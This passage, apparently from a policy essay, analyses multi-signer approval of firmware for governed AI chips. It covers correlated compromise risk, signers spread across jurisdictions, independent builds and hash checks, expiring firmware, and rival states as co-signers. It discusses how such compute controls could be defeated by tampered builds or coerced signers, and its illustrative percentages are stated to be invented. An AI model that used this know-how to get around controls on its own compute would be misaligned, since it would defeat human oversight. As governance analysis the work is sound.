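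Under the old assumption that signers fail independently, the 3-of-5 rule was about 43 times safer than a lone signer. With the shared event included, it is only about 4.5 times safer, and that event accounts for about nine-tenths of the rule's risk.

| Rule | Attacker succeeds, no shared event | With a 1% shared event | With a 0.1% shared event | Refusals block a good update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
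| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.22% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from three signers to five barely reduces the risk if there is a 1% chance of an event that affects all the signers at once, and it makes a blocked update far more likely. Effort is better spent on reducing what the signers have in common.

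These percentages are invented, and a clean record can't establish the real ones. If the root key had a 1% chance each year of an event that defeated all its safeguards, 16 years without one would be 85% likely. At 5% a year, the chance would be 44%. The shared event would matter less than the separate compromises in a 3-of-5 rule only if it happened less often than about once in 860 years.

The compromises of different signers may also not be independent. The 5% figure assumes that compromises happen by chance, but a government that needs three signatures can keep targeting the signers until it has them. The FBI attributes both the Bybit and Ronin thefts to North Korea, which had a great deal to gain by persisting.

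### What independence requires

A shared event does less damage if it captures fewer signers than the threshold. If the 1% event captures only two of the five, the attacker still has to compromise one of the other three, and the total chance of failure falls from 1.1% to about 0.26%. No single court, supplier, building or program should therefore have power over enough signers to meet the threshold. With five signers and a threshold of three, the signers should be spread across at least three jurisdictions, with no more than two in any one. If two jurisdictions had two signers each, and each pair had its own 1% event, the total would be about 0.4%.

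A signer's jurisdiction depends on more than its nationality. A European institute that kept its signing module in a data centre in Virginia could be ordered to sign by American courts as well as its own. Allied governments may also act together, so signers in three allied countries are less independent than their separate legal systems suggest.

Signers should also compile the firmware themselves and sign only if its hash matches that of the vendor's file. At SolarWinds, where intruders changed the program during compilation, a second build elsewhere would have exposed the change. The vendor would have to give every signer its source code, which a company like Nvidia would be reluctant to do for a rival government. The signers would also need to get their compilers from different places, since a shared compiler that had been tampered with would give them all the same bad file. A small processor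 that runs only the rules would make this much easier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects its firmware and logical design to be easier to verify after the fact than its physical defences.

Comparing hashes helps only if each signer can trust the screen that shows them. The signing device should calculate and display the hash of the exact file it is about to sign. The signer should compare it with the hash from their own build, on a machine that does not depend on the vendor's website. Bybit's signers had separate devices but, according to Fierman, did not use them to check the details. The devices should also come from more than one maker.

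A matching hash shows that the vendor's file came from the source code, but somebody still has to understand the code. Signers can easily read a settings file that lowers a compute cap from $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations to $3 \times 10^{21}$, but a complete firmware image may take a team of engineers weeks to examine. The root key avoids most of this difficulty because it is allowed to sign only one kind of short record. A governed chip could similarly accept frequent changes only as short, readable settings, and require more signatures and a waiting period for new code. At Bybit, by contrast, the approvals needed to move money were also enough to replace the wallet's program.

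Deadlines weaken all these checks. If firmware expires every 90 days and a signer finds something odd in the last week, the signer has to approve a file it does not understand or risk locking everybody's chips. ICANN relaxed its quorum in 2020 because signatures were about to expire. Signers need to be able to extend the previous version, which they have already examined, and they need enough time to do it. Ronin's experience also suggests that any permission to sign for somebody else should end automatically.

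### Rival states as signers

Rival governments easily meet some of these conditions. No court has power over both the United States and China. Both have engineers who can examine firmware and a strong reason to look for tricks by the other. Neither would knowingly sign firmware that secretly lifted the compute cap for a laboratory the other favoured.

The same hostility makes them likely to refuse together with their allies. In the earlier calculation, each of five signers independently had a 10% chance of refusing a good update, so a 3-of-5 rule blocked only 0.9% of good updates. If there is also a 10% chance on each update that a quarrel makes three signers refuse at once, the rule would block about 10.8% of good updates, and the chance of getting four quarterly updates through in a year would fall from about 97% to 63%. If extending the old rules also took three signatures, the quarrel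 would block the extension too, and chips with expiring firmware would lock down.

Aarne and Petrie consider accepting deadlock among the signers. They suggest that some people may want advanced AI development to proceed only with the consent of all the major powers, given what is at stake for everyone. Accepting deadlock would be most practical if the chips that run finished AI models could fall back on a baseline of permitted work while the chips used for research stopped. But a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign anything, disabling everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

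An alternative is an agreement in which chips only report what they have done. Chips would then keep running even if the parties disagreed over new limits. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules, because a state that caught a rival cheating could respond immediately, without first having to break the restrictions on its own chips. However, nothing in the chip would prevent the cheating.

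Rivals can also share a weakness. If both governments approve a file that one American company wrote and compiled, without either building it independently, one break-in at that company could deceive them both. They would also share the physical chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, which gives each a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not do the same with the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licence check might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

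The root key is a possible model for dividing the work between two groups. Governments could negotiate a rule and sign its readable text, while technical officers from separate organisations checked that the firmware did what the text required. A chip would need a quorum from each group for a new rule, so an attacker would have to deceive both. Officers with no stake in the rule would have less reason to refuse to sign, and if they could extend the last agreed version without the governments, a quarrel between governments would not lock the chips. But this would give a small group of technicians the power to decide whether the world's AI chips keep running, which governments might not accept.
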